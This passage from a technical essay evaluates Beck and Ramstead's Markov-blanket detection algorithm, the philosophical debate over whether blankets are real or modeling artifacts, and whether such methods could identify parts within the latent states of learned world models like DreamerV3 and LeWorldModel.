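Here λ(t) sets the strength of the heat source at the flame, and σ² sets how freely the flame's speed can vary. The DMBD algorithm has no variable for the boundary's position, only labels for the elements.

### Newton's cradle

Beck and Ramstead tested DMBD on four simulations. For each one, they showed the fit with the highest ELBO out of at least ten.

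In the first simulation, five equal balls hang in a row, just touching. Lifting and releasing the ball at one end makes the ball at the other end swing out, and the motion repeats in reverse. Beck and Ramstead started the simulation with zero, one, two or three balls lifted to the same random angle, and also displaced every ball by a small random amount.

Two solutions kept appearing. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are moving, on either side of the cradle, and the environment is the balls that are nearly still. Balls join the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so most of the time no ball has the boundary label. In the other solution, the stationary balls are the boundary, the balls that swing out on one side are the object, and those that swing out on the other side are the environment. When two or more balls were lifted, the balls that moved together always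 had the same label.

Beck and Ramstead say that people tend to see the cradle in one of these two ways, as a single pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. They also ran a method with fixed labels, which uses the forces between the balls. It always found one object, centered on the middle ball, however many balls they had lifted. The same thing happened with the chain of five variables above, where Friston's rule chose the middle one because it had the most connections. The result of a method that looks only at connections can't depend on which balls are moving, so this is an easy baseline for DMBD to beat.

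The second solution fits the idea of a blanket better than the first, because the stationary balls carry the momentum from one side to the other. In the first solution, the moving ball hits the stationary balls with nothing in between.

The model's rules also explain why a boundary appears at each collision in the first solution. Labels can't change directly between external and internal, so a ball that goes from one to the other must be labeled as boundary in between. Once the fit labels balls by whether they are moving, some kind of boundary around the collisions is therefore guaranteed.

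Beck and Ramstead also looked at the hidden variables for the object, boundary and environment, with four dimensions for each. These variables were highly correlated and persisted even when no ball had the corresponding label. Beck and Ramstead consider this consistent with the FEP's claim that internal states represent external ones. But the cradle is a single machine repeating one motion, so we would expect three coupled summaries of it to be correlated anyway.

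### A burning fuse

The fuse test is the most direct response to the flame objection. The simulated fuse is a line of fuel particles whose spacing varies slightly at random. A particle ignites when it reaches a critical temperature, and its heat spreads to its neighbors. Oxidizer diffuses in from the side and controls how quickly the burning particles release heat. Even without randomness, a flame in this kind of model can move smoothly, in regular pulses or chaotically.

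Beck and Ramstead varied the amount of fuel along the fuse, the supply of oxidizer over time and the ignition temperature. For each of 200 flames, they recorded fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 locations and 800 points in time, for a total of 96 million numbers.

In the most common result, the burning zone is the object, and its boundary moves along the fuse with it. The boundary has two roles, one for the front of the burning zone and one for the back. The object has only one role, while the environment, which includes both burned and unburned fuse, has several. In the example Beck and Ramstead show, the flame goes out partway through the recording, and the object label disappears with it.

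The hidden variable for the inside of the flame was only weakly related to the flame's position, and seemed to track only how much heat the flame released. The variable for the *environment* tracked the flame's position best. Beck and Ramstead call this curious, and connect it to work on how living things shape their surroundings. A simpler explanation is that a flame may burn much the same way wherever it is on the fuse. Its own temperature and fuel would then reveal little about its position, whereas the state of the fuse around it depends on how far the flame has traveled.

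Some runs gave what Beck and Ramstead call "less sensible solutions", in which the object was sometimes the burned part of the fuse behind the flame and the boundary was sometimes the zone releasing heat. They prefer the usual solution because it had the highest ELBO, which is a reasonable way to choose between fits of the same model. But the alternative is close to the definition in their own mathematical treatment, where the boundary is the point between burned and unburned fuse, so we could have called it sensible too if its ELBO had been the highest.

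### The Lorenz attractor

The third test uses the Lorenz equations, which also drove the chemistry of Friston's soup. They describe a point in three-dimensional space that circles one of two lobes for a while, then switches to the other at times that are hard to predict. DMBD received the point's three coordinates as the measurements of a single element.

It labeled the point "object" near the left lobe, "environment" near the right lobe, and "boundary" while the point was passing between them. Beck and Ramstead suggest we could think of this as one object that changes its identity when it crosses a boundary.

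This is a useful way to divide up the recording, but it has little to do with separating a thing from its surroundings. There is only one element, and it is labelled as object, boundary or environment at any moment, so the three never exist together. As with the cradle, the model's rules guarantee a boundary label between the other two. DMBD only had to discover that the two lobes need different descriptions.

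### An artificial cell

The last test uses Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on how far apart they are. In the "rotator" version, randomly arranged particles quickly form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating arms that look like flagella, and the nucleus tightens.

Beck and Ramstead gave each of the 11 objects they allowed two hidden dimensions for its boundary and two for its interior, with one role for each, to encourage the algorithm to find compact objects. In the example they show, it used five:

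- the disordered soup at the start
- the simple membrane
- the complex membrane, with its arms
- the loose nucleus
- the tight nucleus

The first of these five is the state from which the cell forms, and the other four are two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus, so they don't all exist at once. DMBD gives the membrane a new label when its behavior changes, whereas most people would say that the cell has one membrane that changes shape. A new label makes sense if an object's type depends on the statistics of its boundary, but we can't tell from the label whether we are still looking at the same object. For example, we would need another way to follow an individual caterpillar as it becomes a butterfly.

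The cell is also the clearest example of particles being reassigned from one object to another. Eight particles move around between the nucleus and the membrane. As the membrane pulses, their labels regularly change from nucleus to "organelle" to membrane and back. Beck and Ramstead do not explain how the organelle fits into their list of five objects.

### How convincing are the tests?

The tests show that an algorithm can fit a model with a moving boundary, and that it often puts the boundary where a person would. A blanket therefore doesn't have to consist of the same matter over time.

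Beck and Ramstead say that their demonstrations "show definitively" that the framework can model such objects, and that this resolves the debate empirically. I don't think the demonstrations can do that, because DMBD assumes a blanket from the start, so its labels aren't evidence that there is one. To test whether the flame has a blanket, we would want to fit the same model with the forbidden couplings allowed and see whether it explains the recording better. We could also measure how much information the two sides share once we know the history of the boundary, but Beck and Ramstead don't report either test.

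The fuse is also an easier case than the candle. Friston worried about gas molecules leaving the flame. In the fuse simulation, the elements are fixed locations, and the boundary moves across them. Each element influences its neighbors in the same way throughout.

Nave's point about organisms rebuilding their own boundaries is harder to answer. In Beck and Ramstead's general model, an object could help maintain its own boundary. The simpler version they tested can follow a boundary that some process maintains, but can't represent that process.

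Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by eye. One of their stated aims is for the results to "largely agree with human intuition", and they write in the abstract that the algorithm "correctly labels the components" of all four systems. They do not give an accuracy score for any of them. A score would be easy to calculate for the fuse, for example, because the simulation records exactly where heat is being released, so we could count how many locations have the right label at each moment.

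DMBD was compared with only one other method, the fixed-label method, and only on Newton's cradle. It was not compared with standard ways of dividing up a recording, such as ordinary clustering, or with simple rules. Sorting the balls by speed would give something close to the more common solution for the cradle. Checking which side of the midpoint the Lorenz point is on would mostly separate the two lobes. For the fuse, a simple rule would be to look for places where fuel is disappearing. If these rules work as well as DMBD, the labels alone are not evidence that looking for blankets helped. DMBD might still be more useful because the same algorithm handled all four systems, although someone had to choose suitable settings for each.

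One such setting is the number of roles. According to the *pyDMBD* documentation, results are "more sensible" with a few roles for each label, especially for traveling waves such as the flame. The fuse model had 12 roles in total, while the cell model had only one for each boundary and interior. Adjusting a model until it works is fine, but Beck and Ramstead fitted all four models to the complete data, so we don't know how well the settings would carry over to a new recording. They also don't report how often each solution appeared or how far apart the ELBOs were. We would need those numbers to know whether someone running DMBD on an unfamiliar system could trust the best of ten runs.

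No independent group appears to have published a replication of the four tests. Possati's program instead adapts the algorithm to design problems. The *pyDMBD* code also includes scripts for Friston's soup and for a flock of birds that spreads apart, but Beck and Ramstead's paper has no results for either. The flock would be a good test of the grasshopper problem because each bird is an element that moves through space and the flock has no fixed location.

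## Are the blankets in the system or in the model?

A Markov blanket is defined by probabilities over variables that someone has to choose. Critics of the FEP conclude that blankets belong to models, and that a researcher who reports a blanket as the edge of a cell, a mind or an agent has mistaken a feature of the model for a feature of the system. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of this argument and drew 35 published commentaries. The paper predates Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, but most of its argument applies to the algorithm too.

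### From contour lines to mountains

Bruineberg and colleagues separate two ideas that share a name. A "Pearl blanket" is a set of variables in a statistical model. A statistician who knows their values can ignore the model's other variables when estimating a particular one. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary that an organism would have even if nobody modeled it. They compare the difference to a map, where the mountains represent something in the landscape but the contour lines only help people read the map. Markov blankets began as a modeling tool, like the contour lines, but much of the FEP literature treats them as real boundaries.

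Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. A Markov blanket is a pattern of independence among the variables of a model.
2. The pattern depends on which variables the modeler includes, how finely the modeler divides the system, and which data are available.
3. Modelers make these choices to suit a question, and usually prefer the simplest model that fits well enough.
4. Where an organism ends does not depend on anyone's question.
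5. So to get from a blanket to an organism's boundary, we need a further premise saying why this model, out of all those that fit, divides things where the world does.

Bruineberg and colleagues say that this premise needs an argument, that the mathematics doesn't contain one, and that nobody has given one. They don't claim to have shown that the premise is false.

The critics quote a 2018 paper by Micah Allen and Friston as an example of moving from a claim about the model to a claim about the world. The paper first states that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which a skeptic could accept. On the next page, it states that a system's existence depends on conserving "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Allen sides with the critics in his own commentary. He complains that researchers borrow computational terms without fitting or testing a model, and he lists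 some of his own papers as examples.

Friston's simulated soup has the same gap. He computed the blanket from a table that records only the chemical influences. A table that included the forces between the molecules might give a different blanket, and the definition of a blanket doesn't specify which table to use.

### A hammer in the blanket

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee with a hammer, the leg kicks. Either the hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the spinal neurons behind the kick fire. In Pearl's terms, the hammer and the command are co-parents of that firing, so the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket. If we take the command as the inside, the usual rule makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary.

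We can move the hammer outside the blanket by adding detail to the graph. The hammer stretches a muscle, which sends the neurons a signal. If we put the muscle between the hammer and the neurons, it replaces the hammer as the co-parent. Both graphs are correct, but they put the boundary in different places. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that adding detail has a natural stopping point. They cite Michael Anderson, who points out that there is always a cause even closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

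The example shows that the location of a blanket depends on the choice of variables. Once we have chosen them, however, whether inside and outside are independent given the blanket is a fact about the system, and data can count for or against that independence. Similarly, the number of people who live near a town depends on what we count as near, but once we settle on ten kilometers, the number is a fact about the town. We can therefore learn something about a system by searching for blankets, provided that we test the independence against data instead of assuming it.

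### Inference with a model and inference within a model

Bruineberg and colleagues think the confusion persists because two research programs use the same mathematics.

They call one "inference with a model". An organism has to infer what is happening around it from its senses, and we can describe it as using a model to do so. Neuroscientists then try to discover which model. In one study they cite, researchers used brain recordings and eye tracking to compare several models of how people direct their gaze. Blankets may simplify the calculations in such work, but the work doesn't require believing that the brain or the eye has one.

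The other is "inference within a model". Here a scientist represents the organism and its surroundings together as one network, then looks for the organism in the network. Friston's soup is the original example, and DMBD belongs here too. This program needs the missing premise, and Bruineberg and colleagues consider three attitudes that someone might take to it:

- A literalist holds that the world really is a network of nested blankets. They call this "blanket-oriented ontology", or BOO, and say that it would have to be the starting point of the research and could not be a result.
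- A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries. The realist owes us a reason for preferring one model, and Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that anyone who had such a reason would no longer need the blanket.
- An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world this way. They find this unobjectionable but less interesting.

Some realists have tried to narrow down which blankets are real by counting only those whose insides minimize free energy. This test doesn't exclude much. One of the critics' earlier papers shows that a steam engine's governor, a pair of spinning weights that controls the engine's speed, also minimizes free energy.

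In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja and colleagues object to this generality. They see the trick as using blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every subject. Once we draw a blanket around something, we can describe its inside as inferring its outside, and we can draw a blanket around almost anything. If they are right, the FEP's wide reach comes from the method of description and tells us little about what cells and brains have in common.

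Raja and colleagues and Ramstead, in his reply to them, agree that if the FEP is fully general, then flames have blankets. Raja and colleagues say that flames have none, so the FEP isn't general, whereas Ramstead rejects their premise about flames. This answers the counterexample, but not the worry that blankets are too easy to draw. Beck and Ramstead add that the alternative to the FEP that Raja and colleagues reach is maximum entropy, which recent work has shown to be closely related to the FEP. But maximum entropy is a rule for choosing a probability distribution when we know only a few facts. If the FEP is equivalent to such a rule, that rather supports the view that the FEP is a way of building models.

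Facchin's commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”* (2022), argues that even the instrumentalist program fails, because it is circular. We have to know which variable we mean before we can look for its blanket, so we can't use blankets to find out which variables make up a system.

This circularity is a good objection to the rule of parents, children and co-parents, but DMBD avoids it by estimating the inside, the blanket and the outside together, as many statistical methods do with unknowns that depend on each other. The choice between candidate partitions then depends on the ELBO. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge this when they write that picking the best partition means stepping "outside of the logic of the FEP itself". This is close to the explicit extra premise that Bruineberg and colleagues had been asking for.

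### What the defenders replied

Several commentators deny that there are two kinds of blanket. Ramstead says that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different modeling contexts. Friston agrees that both are ordinary Markov blankets, and says that the FEP does use them in an ontological sense. He also allows that there are many ways to carve nature at its joints.

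Bruineberg and colleagues respond that a Friston blanket adds assumptions which Pearl's definition lacks. In a system without memory, the present state separates the past from the future, so it is a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. But they quote Friston, Da Costa and Parr, who wrote in their reply to Biehl and colleagues that the FEP is not about such blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues' argument seems right, and the disagreement between steady-state independence and path independence shows how much the added assumptions matter.

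The best realist reply comes from Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff, who accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy". They argue that we can believe blankets pick out real boundaries without believing that blankets themselves exist in nature, just as a hiker can use closely spaced contour lines to find a cliff without expecting to see lines painted on the rock. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that this position is possible, but answer that it still requires a stable, non-arbitrary match between the model and its target. Contour lines have such a match because surveyors measured the height of the ground. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, researchers have so far applied the blanket formalism only to toy systems where they took the match for granted.

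The philosopher Mel Andrews asks what error "reification" is supposed to be. All models contain idealizations, and using one is harmless until it leads us to misunderstand what causes what. Bruineberg and colleagues provisionally accept this as the definition of reification. It gives us a useful standard for the algorithms, because a false blanket does mislead us about causes. We would wrongly expect that someone who controls the boundary can ignore everything beyond it.

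Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggest that a blanket might also be in the agent's head. People and animals may build a model of which events depend on their own actions and which don't, and so draw a line between themselves and the world. We could test this by checking whether they explore more when they are unsure what they control. The line could also be in the wrong place. Yon and Corlett think this may happen in psychosis when patients believe they control events that they don't.

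In the replies, Ramstead and Andrews take an instrumentalist view of blankets, while Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and several others are realists about them. In a 2019 paper, Ramstead and his co-authors had described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological".

### Labels that earn their keep

By 2025, Ramstead had taken a more modest position with Beck. They write that they don't mean to imply that labeled objects have "some kind of metaphysical significance". In their view, good labels are useful for prediction, generalization and compressing data, and a label is meaningless if it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about what we observe. They give the example of a proton, which is made up of many smaller particles. Someone who knows that a thing is a proton, and how it is moving, can predict what it will do without thinking about those particles.

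They contrast this with the usual FEP claim that things minimize surprise, which they call a tautology. They claim instead that labeling something as an object of a certain type minimizes the labeler's surprise, and this could turn out to be false.

The same paper also takes a more realist view, describing the FEP as a way to represent boundaries that "are not fictive" and correspond to distinct, separable objects. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm doesn't support this claim, and they could defend the modest position without it.

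A label can easily reduce uncertainty about an observation if it is computed from that same observation. Suppose a reading is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If we label the readings from 1 to 4 "low" and the rest "high", knowing the label leaves only 2 bits. But stating the label takes 1 bit, so the total is still 3 bits, and the two labels don't correspond to any real division. The ELBO is a better criterion than the reduction in uncertainty alone because it includes a penalty for the information needed to state the labels.

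Beck and Ramstead also specify *future* observations, which rules out this trick. By that standard, the labels for the cradle, the fuse and the cell aren't yet justified, because the fits used the complete recordings and the current version of DMBD is unreliable for prediction.

When a label predicts well, many other labels may too. "Northern half of the country" is useful for forecasting temperature, although nothing changes abruptly at the halfway line. Usefulness can justify drawing a boundary for a purpose, but it isn't enough to show where an agent ends.

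### Which faults do all clustering methods share?

Much of the case against DMBD would apply equally to k-means, probably the most familiar clustering method. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centers among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps. If the points are evenly scattered, k-means still returns three groups when asked for three. Measuring one variable in meters instead of kilometers or starting from different centers can change the groups.

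Clustering also requires choosing the variables, the scale and the number of groups in advance, so this problem isn't specific to blanket detection. DMBD does better than k-means in one respect, because the user sets only the maximum number of objects. Statisticians still use clustering despite these problems, but they have learned not to assume that a cluster exists just because a program returned one.

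Runs may differ because some fits are stuck at poor solutions, in which case more runs will help, or because there are several good solutions, in which case they won't. Several good solutions can all be real, just as we can divide a country by river basin or by language and both divisions correspond to something. But two partitions can also contradict each other. In one of DMBD's two solutions for Newton's cradle, the stationary balls are the environment, and in the other they are the boundary through which everything must pass. Which solution describes the collisions better depends on how the balls behave.

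The more serious problem, which is specific to blankets, is that DMBD assumes the property a blanket implies. It sets the direct couplings between inside and outside to zero from the start, so in its model they can affect each other only through the boundary. A program like k-means, by contrast, groups points that are close together, and they are close even when the grouping is arbitrary.

A small example without time shows how a model can contain a blanket that the system lacks. Suppose we record three quantities, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. None is a blanket between the other two, because holding any one fixed leaves a correlation of 1/3 between the others. Now we label them s, b and z and fit a Gaussian model that allows no direct link between s and z. The best fit matches the two correlations that involve b exactly, but predicts a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 between s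 and z instead of 0.5. In the model, b is a blanket only because we ruled out that link. Since the three quantities are interchangeable, we could give any of them the role of b and get an equally good fit, so different runs might return different blankets.

A researcher can detect the mistake by also fitting a second model that allows the link between s and z, but not by fitting the first model alone. With 1,000 independent observations, the second model's log probability will be higher by about 59 on average. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for penalizing extra parameters, subtracts only about 3.5 for the additional link, so the model without a blanket scores much better.

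### When requirements draw the boundary

Possati's constrained version of DMBD, C-DMBD, openly uses the modeler's purposes to help decide where the boundary goes. His subject is product design, where a designer normally decides to make, say, a cup and then adjusts its dimensions. Possati wants to start from measurements and a list of what the object must do, and infer what kind of surface it needs.

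C-DMBD maximizes

ELBO − Σ λ_k v_k

where v_k is the amount by which requirement k is violated:

v_k = w_k × max(0, |φ_k − τ_k| − ε_k)

Here φ_k is a property of the blanket, such as its average outer temperature, τ_k is the target, ε_k is the tolerance and w_k is the importance of the requirement. The multiplier λ_k starts at zero. After each round, the program adds a fixed fraction of the remaining violation to λ_k, up to a ceiling, so a requirement counts for more the longer it stays unmet.

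For example, Possati requires an espresso cup's outer temperature to be within 7.5 °C of 47.5 °C, and gives this requirement a weight of 1.5. If the blanket's outer temperature is 31 °C, it is 9 degrees below the acceptable range, and the weighted violation is 13.5. With his step size of 0.12, the multiplier grows by 1.62 per round and would reach its ceiling of 15 in the tenth round. Any element that would increase the violation by joining the blanket gets a lower score for the blanket label.

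Possati tested this on simulated cups. Each cup has 30 elements along its height, and each element has seven measurements at each of 50 time points: inner and outer temperature, the temperature gradient across the wall, heat flow, radius, curvature and wall thickness. A linear model with no direct coupling between inside and outside generates the data. The table gives the most common blanket size over repeated runs.

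| Data | Requirements | Elements in the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Double-walled cup, outside at about 31 °C | Espresso cup | 3 |
| Same | Travel mug | 21 |
| Single-walled tea cup, outside at about 83 °C | Outer temperature between 25 and about 77 °C | 2 |
| Same | Outer temperature of 80 °C | 11 |
| Nearly identical readings from all elements | Espresso cup | 6 |
| Same | Travel mug | 3 |

Possati meant the first pair of results to show one type of surface working in two different ways. But by his definition, the type stays the same only if the blanket's elements do, so a change from 3 elements to 21 is a change of type, as he acknowledges. The tea cup's blanket jumps from 2 elements to 11, which he uses as evidence that a gradual change in requirements can produce a sudden change of type. The jump occurs only at the last of the 18 temperatures he tried.

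The last pair matters most for the question of artifacts. The readings contained almost no information about where a boundary might be, and the requirements determined its location. All five runs for the espresso cup gave 6 elements, and all five for the travel mug gave 3. Elsewhere in the paper, Possati reports 10 and 8 for this experiment, which doesn't match his table of results.

This outcome follows from the formula. If every partition fits the data equally well, the ELBO is the same for all of them and only the penalties differ. Possati says that the requirements then "constitute" the type of object, and he presents the simulations as an illustration of the theory's consistency rather than as empirical evidence. This may suit a designer, because nobody has made the cup yet. But for someone trying to discover what is already there, agreement between runs can mislead, since all ten runs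 under the same requirements agreed with each other on data with practically no boundary in them.

Possati's program also simplifies the method in a way that limits what we can learn about blankets from its results. It labels each element based on its average readings over time, plus the penalty. Shuffling the 50 moments would not change those averages, so the labels would stay the same. The simulation therefore tests how requirements affect a kind of clustering, and it does not use the missing coupling between inside and outside to assign the labels.

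Before applying C-DMBD's requirements, Possati computes the gap between the log probability of the best partition and that of the runner-up, which would be useful to anyone who runs DMBD. A gap near zero means that the data hardly favor one partition over another. For the tea cup the gap was 0.51, which would make the best partition only about 1.7 times as probable as the next. A modest change to the priors could then change which partition comes out best, even without any requirements. A large gap wouldn't prove that there is a blanket, though, since all the partitions compared assume one.

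In 2025, Possati proposed replacing yes-or-no boundaries with a "Markov blanket density", a number for each point in space that runs from 0, where inside and outside are fully coupled, to 1, where they are fully separated. A graded measure suits real boundaries, which usually separate inside from outside only partly. In the example of three correlated quantities, s and z share about 0.21 bits of information, and holding b fixed reduces this to about 0.08. So b removes 59% of the shared information, while a perfect blanket would remove all of it. But the percentage still depends on which variables we recorded and which we called inside and outside. If b is a collider, holding it fixed can even increase the shared information, which would make the percentage negative.

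### A partition that could have failed to appear

Showing that a blanket isn't an artifact of the method requires a procedure that could have failed to find one. DMBD as published doesn't meet this requirement for a single object, because every model it considers has the zeros built in. The fit may leave a label unused, but that only shows that the remaining labels were enough to describe the recording.

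Searching over many partitions can also make a blanket test too easy to pass. If a test wrongly passes one bad partition in a thousand and a program tries a million bad ones, about a thousand will pass, and the program can report whichever looks best. Zarncke's program has a related weakness because it keeps merging clusters until they pass. A partition should therefore also be tested on data that weren't used to choose it.

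None of this requires settling whether blankets exist in nature. Pearson's test of the chemical spots could have found a blanket but didn't. Pearson chose the variables, but the result depended on how the simulated chemicals behaved.

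## What would count as a part inside a world model's latent state?

A blanket search needs elements to label, a rule by which they influence one another, and noise that is independent across parts of the system. In the house, the elements are temperatures, the rule is the flow of heat, and the noise comes mostly from the weather. A trained world model also contains numbers, a rule for updating them and sometimes noise. But its designers chose these to make predictions accurate and training fast, so these components may not correspond to any object the model has learned about.

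### Three kinds of latent state

Recurrent models carry a memory of fixed size from one time step to the next. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, tested one such model, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and Minecraft. Its latent state h(t) consists of a memory m(t) and a random part r(t):

m(t) = f(m(t − 1), r(t − 1), a(t − 1))

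r(t) ~ p(r | m(t))

Here a is the action and f is a trained, deterministic network. In the second line, the model draws r(t) at random, with probabilities that depend on the memory. r(t) consists of several variables, each of which takes one of a fixed list of values. When the model receives a real image, the probabilities also depend on that image, which is how new information enters the model.

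Transformer models have no such memory. They turn each video frame into tokens, which are vectors that each encode part of the frame, and keep the tokens of past frames. An operation called attention then updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, built an early example for Atari games. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained to play Minecraft, is much larger. With x(t) for the tokens of frame t, and c for the number of past frames the model keeps, its update is in essence the one given in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

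x(t) ~ p(x | x(t − c), …, x(t − 1), a(t − 1))

In Minecraft, each frame has 256 tokens and c is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. Dreamer 4 generates a frame by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in four passes.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict the next latent state without trying to draw the next image. In the JEPA that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present, an encoder turns each frame into a single vector, and a predictor computes the next vector:

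h(t) = encoder(frame t)

predicted h(t + 1) = predictor(h(t), a(t))

The second line is a simplification, because the actual predictor receives several past frames. A version for robots in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses 192 numbers per frame and up to three recent frames. Neither line contains noise. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a JEPA with a random predictor, but says that only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

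| Model | Possible elements | How they influence each other | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Memory units; dice | A recurrent network | Each roll of the dice |
| Dreamer 4 | 256 tokens per frame | Attention over up to 192 frames | Random start of each frame, which the four passes then mix |
| LeWorldModel | The numbers in one vector | A six-layer transformer over a few frames | None |

### What could we label?

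A good element would represent the same thing throughout a recording, and each physical thing would have a separate element or group of elements. None of the obvious candidates meets both conditions on its own.

A hidden unit is a single number in the latent state. Its position in the vector is fixed, but what it encodes can change. *LpWM* (2026) trained a JEPA in which most units are zero at any moment. Which units were active encoded the kind of motion, and their magnitudes encoded the details, so a unit in that model corresponds more to a situation than to an object. Networks also tend to store many more features than they have units, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes as superposition, so one unit helps encode many features. *DSReg* (2026) points out that rotating the latent space has a similar effect, because each number then encodes a mix of several physical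 quantities.

Divisions in a network's layout can also be mistaken for parts of its latent state. DreamerV3 divides its memory into eight blocks, and the recurrent weights between different blocks are all zero. Hafner and colleagues introduced the blocks to save computation, and they feed a blend of the whole memory back in at every step so that the blocks mix. A search for sparse coupling in the recurrent weight matrix alone would miss this mixing and find eight separate objects.

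DreamerV3's dice are the next candidate. The model rolls each one separately after computing the memory, so any two dice are exactly independent given m(t). This independence would hold even if the two dice encoded the two halves of one ball, so although it looks like a blanket, it doesn't show that the dice are separate parts. It also fails over whole histories, because the next memory depends on all the dice at once and is therefore a collider, like the burglar alarm.

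A patch token encodes one square of the image. Like the locations along the burning fuse, it stays in place while things move across it, so a car's label can pass from one patch to the next. Patches may be too fine for a road, which covers many of them, or too coarse to separate a ball from the hand holding it. Dreamer 4's "spatial tokens" are less suitable than their name suggests, because each comes from a learned summary that can draw on the whole image.

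Slots are vectors designed to hold one object each. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) contrasts them with a single undivided vector and describes them as matching persistent parts of the environment. If they work, they pass both tests, but the network that fills them has already found the objects. In some experiments even this step is done by hand. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) gives its encoder the true outline of every object in two simulated environments. Slots can also be too coarse. If a cell occupies one slot, its membrane can't be labeled as blanket and its interior as internal, because an element gets only one label at a time. Slots are better suited to finding groups of objects, such as a robot arm and the cup it is holding.

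Sparse autoencoders can be used to look for elements after a model is trained. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds on three driving models and looked for features that match cars, roads and traffic lights. A feature can be active at many positions in the image at once, so two cars may activate the same "car" feature. A feature is therefore more like a label for a type of thing than for an individual. One concept can also split into several features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that some features in language models are active on more than half of all tokens.

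The features also omit some of the driving models' activity. On average, the standard autoencoder in the larger data set accounted for about 68% of the variance in that activity, but only 44% of the variance in how it changed between consecutive observations. A blanket search relies on these changes, so it could miss a link between two features if they influence each other through the part that the autoencoder discards.

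The last option is to label images decoded from the latent state instead of the state itself. DreamerV3 can decode its state into images, and we could run DMBD on those images as we would on video. Pixels have fixed positions, like patches, and we can check the labels by looking at the images. But images omit whatever is hidden from view, and LeWorldModel's training doesn't include a decoder. Labeling the images would also tell us nothing about how the network works.

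| Element | Does it refer to the same thing over time? | Does one thing occupy one element? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | Not reliably | Unlikely |
| Group of categorical values (a "die") | Not reliably | Nothing in the training encourages it |
| Patch token | Same place, but not the same object | Only if the object happens to fit |
| Learned slot | Yes, if the slots don't swap objects | Yes, if the slots work |
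| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Same type of thing, at best | Often shared or split |
| Decoded pixel | Same place, but not the same object | No, most things cover many pixels |

Patch tokens seem the most promising choice for a first attempt with DMBD, because the algorithm can let labels move between places and no one has to find the objects first.

### Couplings that are almost never zero

In most physical simulations, things influence only what is close to them, so the Jacobian contains many exact zeros. In a neural network, a dense layer connects every input to every output. Attention weights can get very small, but they never reach zero where the design allows a connection.

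Anyone looking for sparse coupling in a network must therefore pick a threshold below which an entry counts as zero. Suppose a token puts 90% of its attention on one neighbor and divides the rest equally among 255 others, so that each gets about 0.04%. Ignoring the 255 seems safe if they vary independently, because their effects mostly cancel. But if they all change together, as when the lights come on in a scene, they contribute a tenth of the total.

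A large weight isn't reliable evidence of an influence either. Lei and colleagues point out that a network can predict well while spreading attention over irrelevant tokens, as long as the relevant one gets some. They tested this on a version of Pong, where the true influences are known. Even with the threshold that gave the closest match to those influences, which nobody would know in practice, the influences read off an ordinary transformer contained 6.37 errors on average. A transformer trained with a penalty on connections had 1.51 errors and predicted about equally well, so training for prediction alone does little to push the weights on irrelevant tokens to zero.

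The environment itself may have few influences that are always zero. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, consider a robot with two arms. The arms are usually too far apart to affect each other, but because they can touch, a single table of influences that covers every situation must link them. The researchers quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros", and they use a separate, sparser table for the states in which the arms are apart. DMBD has one matrix A for the whole recording, so it can represent such a change only by relabeling the elements.

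The length of a time step matters too. If we record only every fourth step of the chain 1–2–3–4–5, variable 1 influences variable 5 between consecutive records, so the chain's zeros disappear. The robot model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) works at four frames per second. A knock can travel through a whole row of touching balls in a quarter of a second, so even a perfect model at that frame rate would directly couple the first ball to the last.

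The size of the Jacobian is also a practical problem. The same model describes each frame with a 16-by-16 grid of patches and 1,408 numbers per patch, so the full Jacobian from one frame to the next would have about 130 billion entries, and their values change with the state. Grouping the numbers by patch leaves 65,536 pairs of patches, but researchers then have to choose how to combine the roughly two million entries for each pair into one measure of influence.

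### Too little noise, or noise in the wrong place

If a system is deterministic and we know its starting state, nothing remains uncertain, so every partition passes a test of conditional independence.

If we don't know the starting state, removing the noise can instead make s and z more strongly correlated given the blanket. In the earlier example, where the blanket adds s and z, their correlation goes from −0.5 to −1, because without noise we can subtract s from the blanket to get z exactly.

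LeWorldModel has this problem and another one. Its training pushes the latent vectors toward a Gaussian distribution in which all the numbers have equal variance and are independent of one another. If this worked perfectly, a search for steady-state blankets would find that every unit is separate from every other even with nothing held fixed. Yet the units could still influence each other strongly. Take two units that follow

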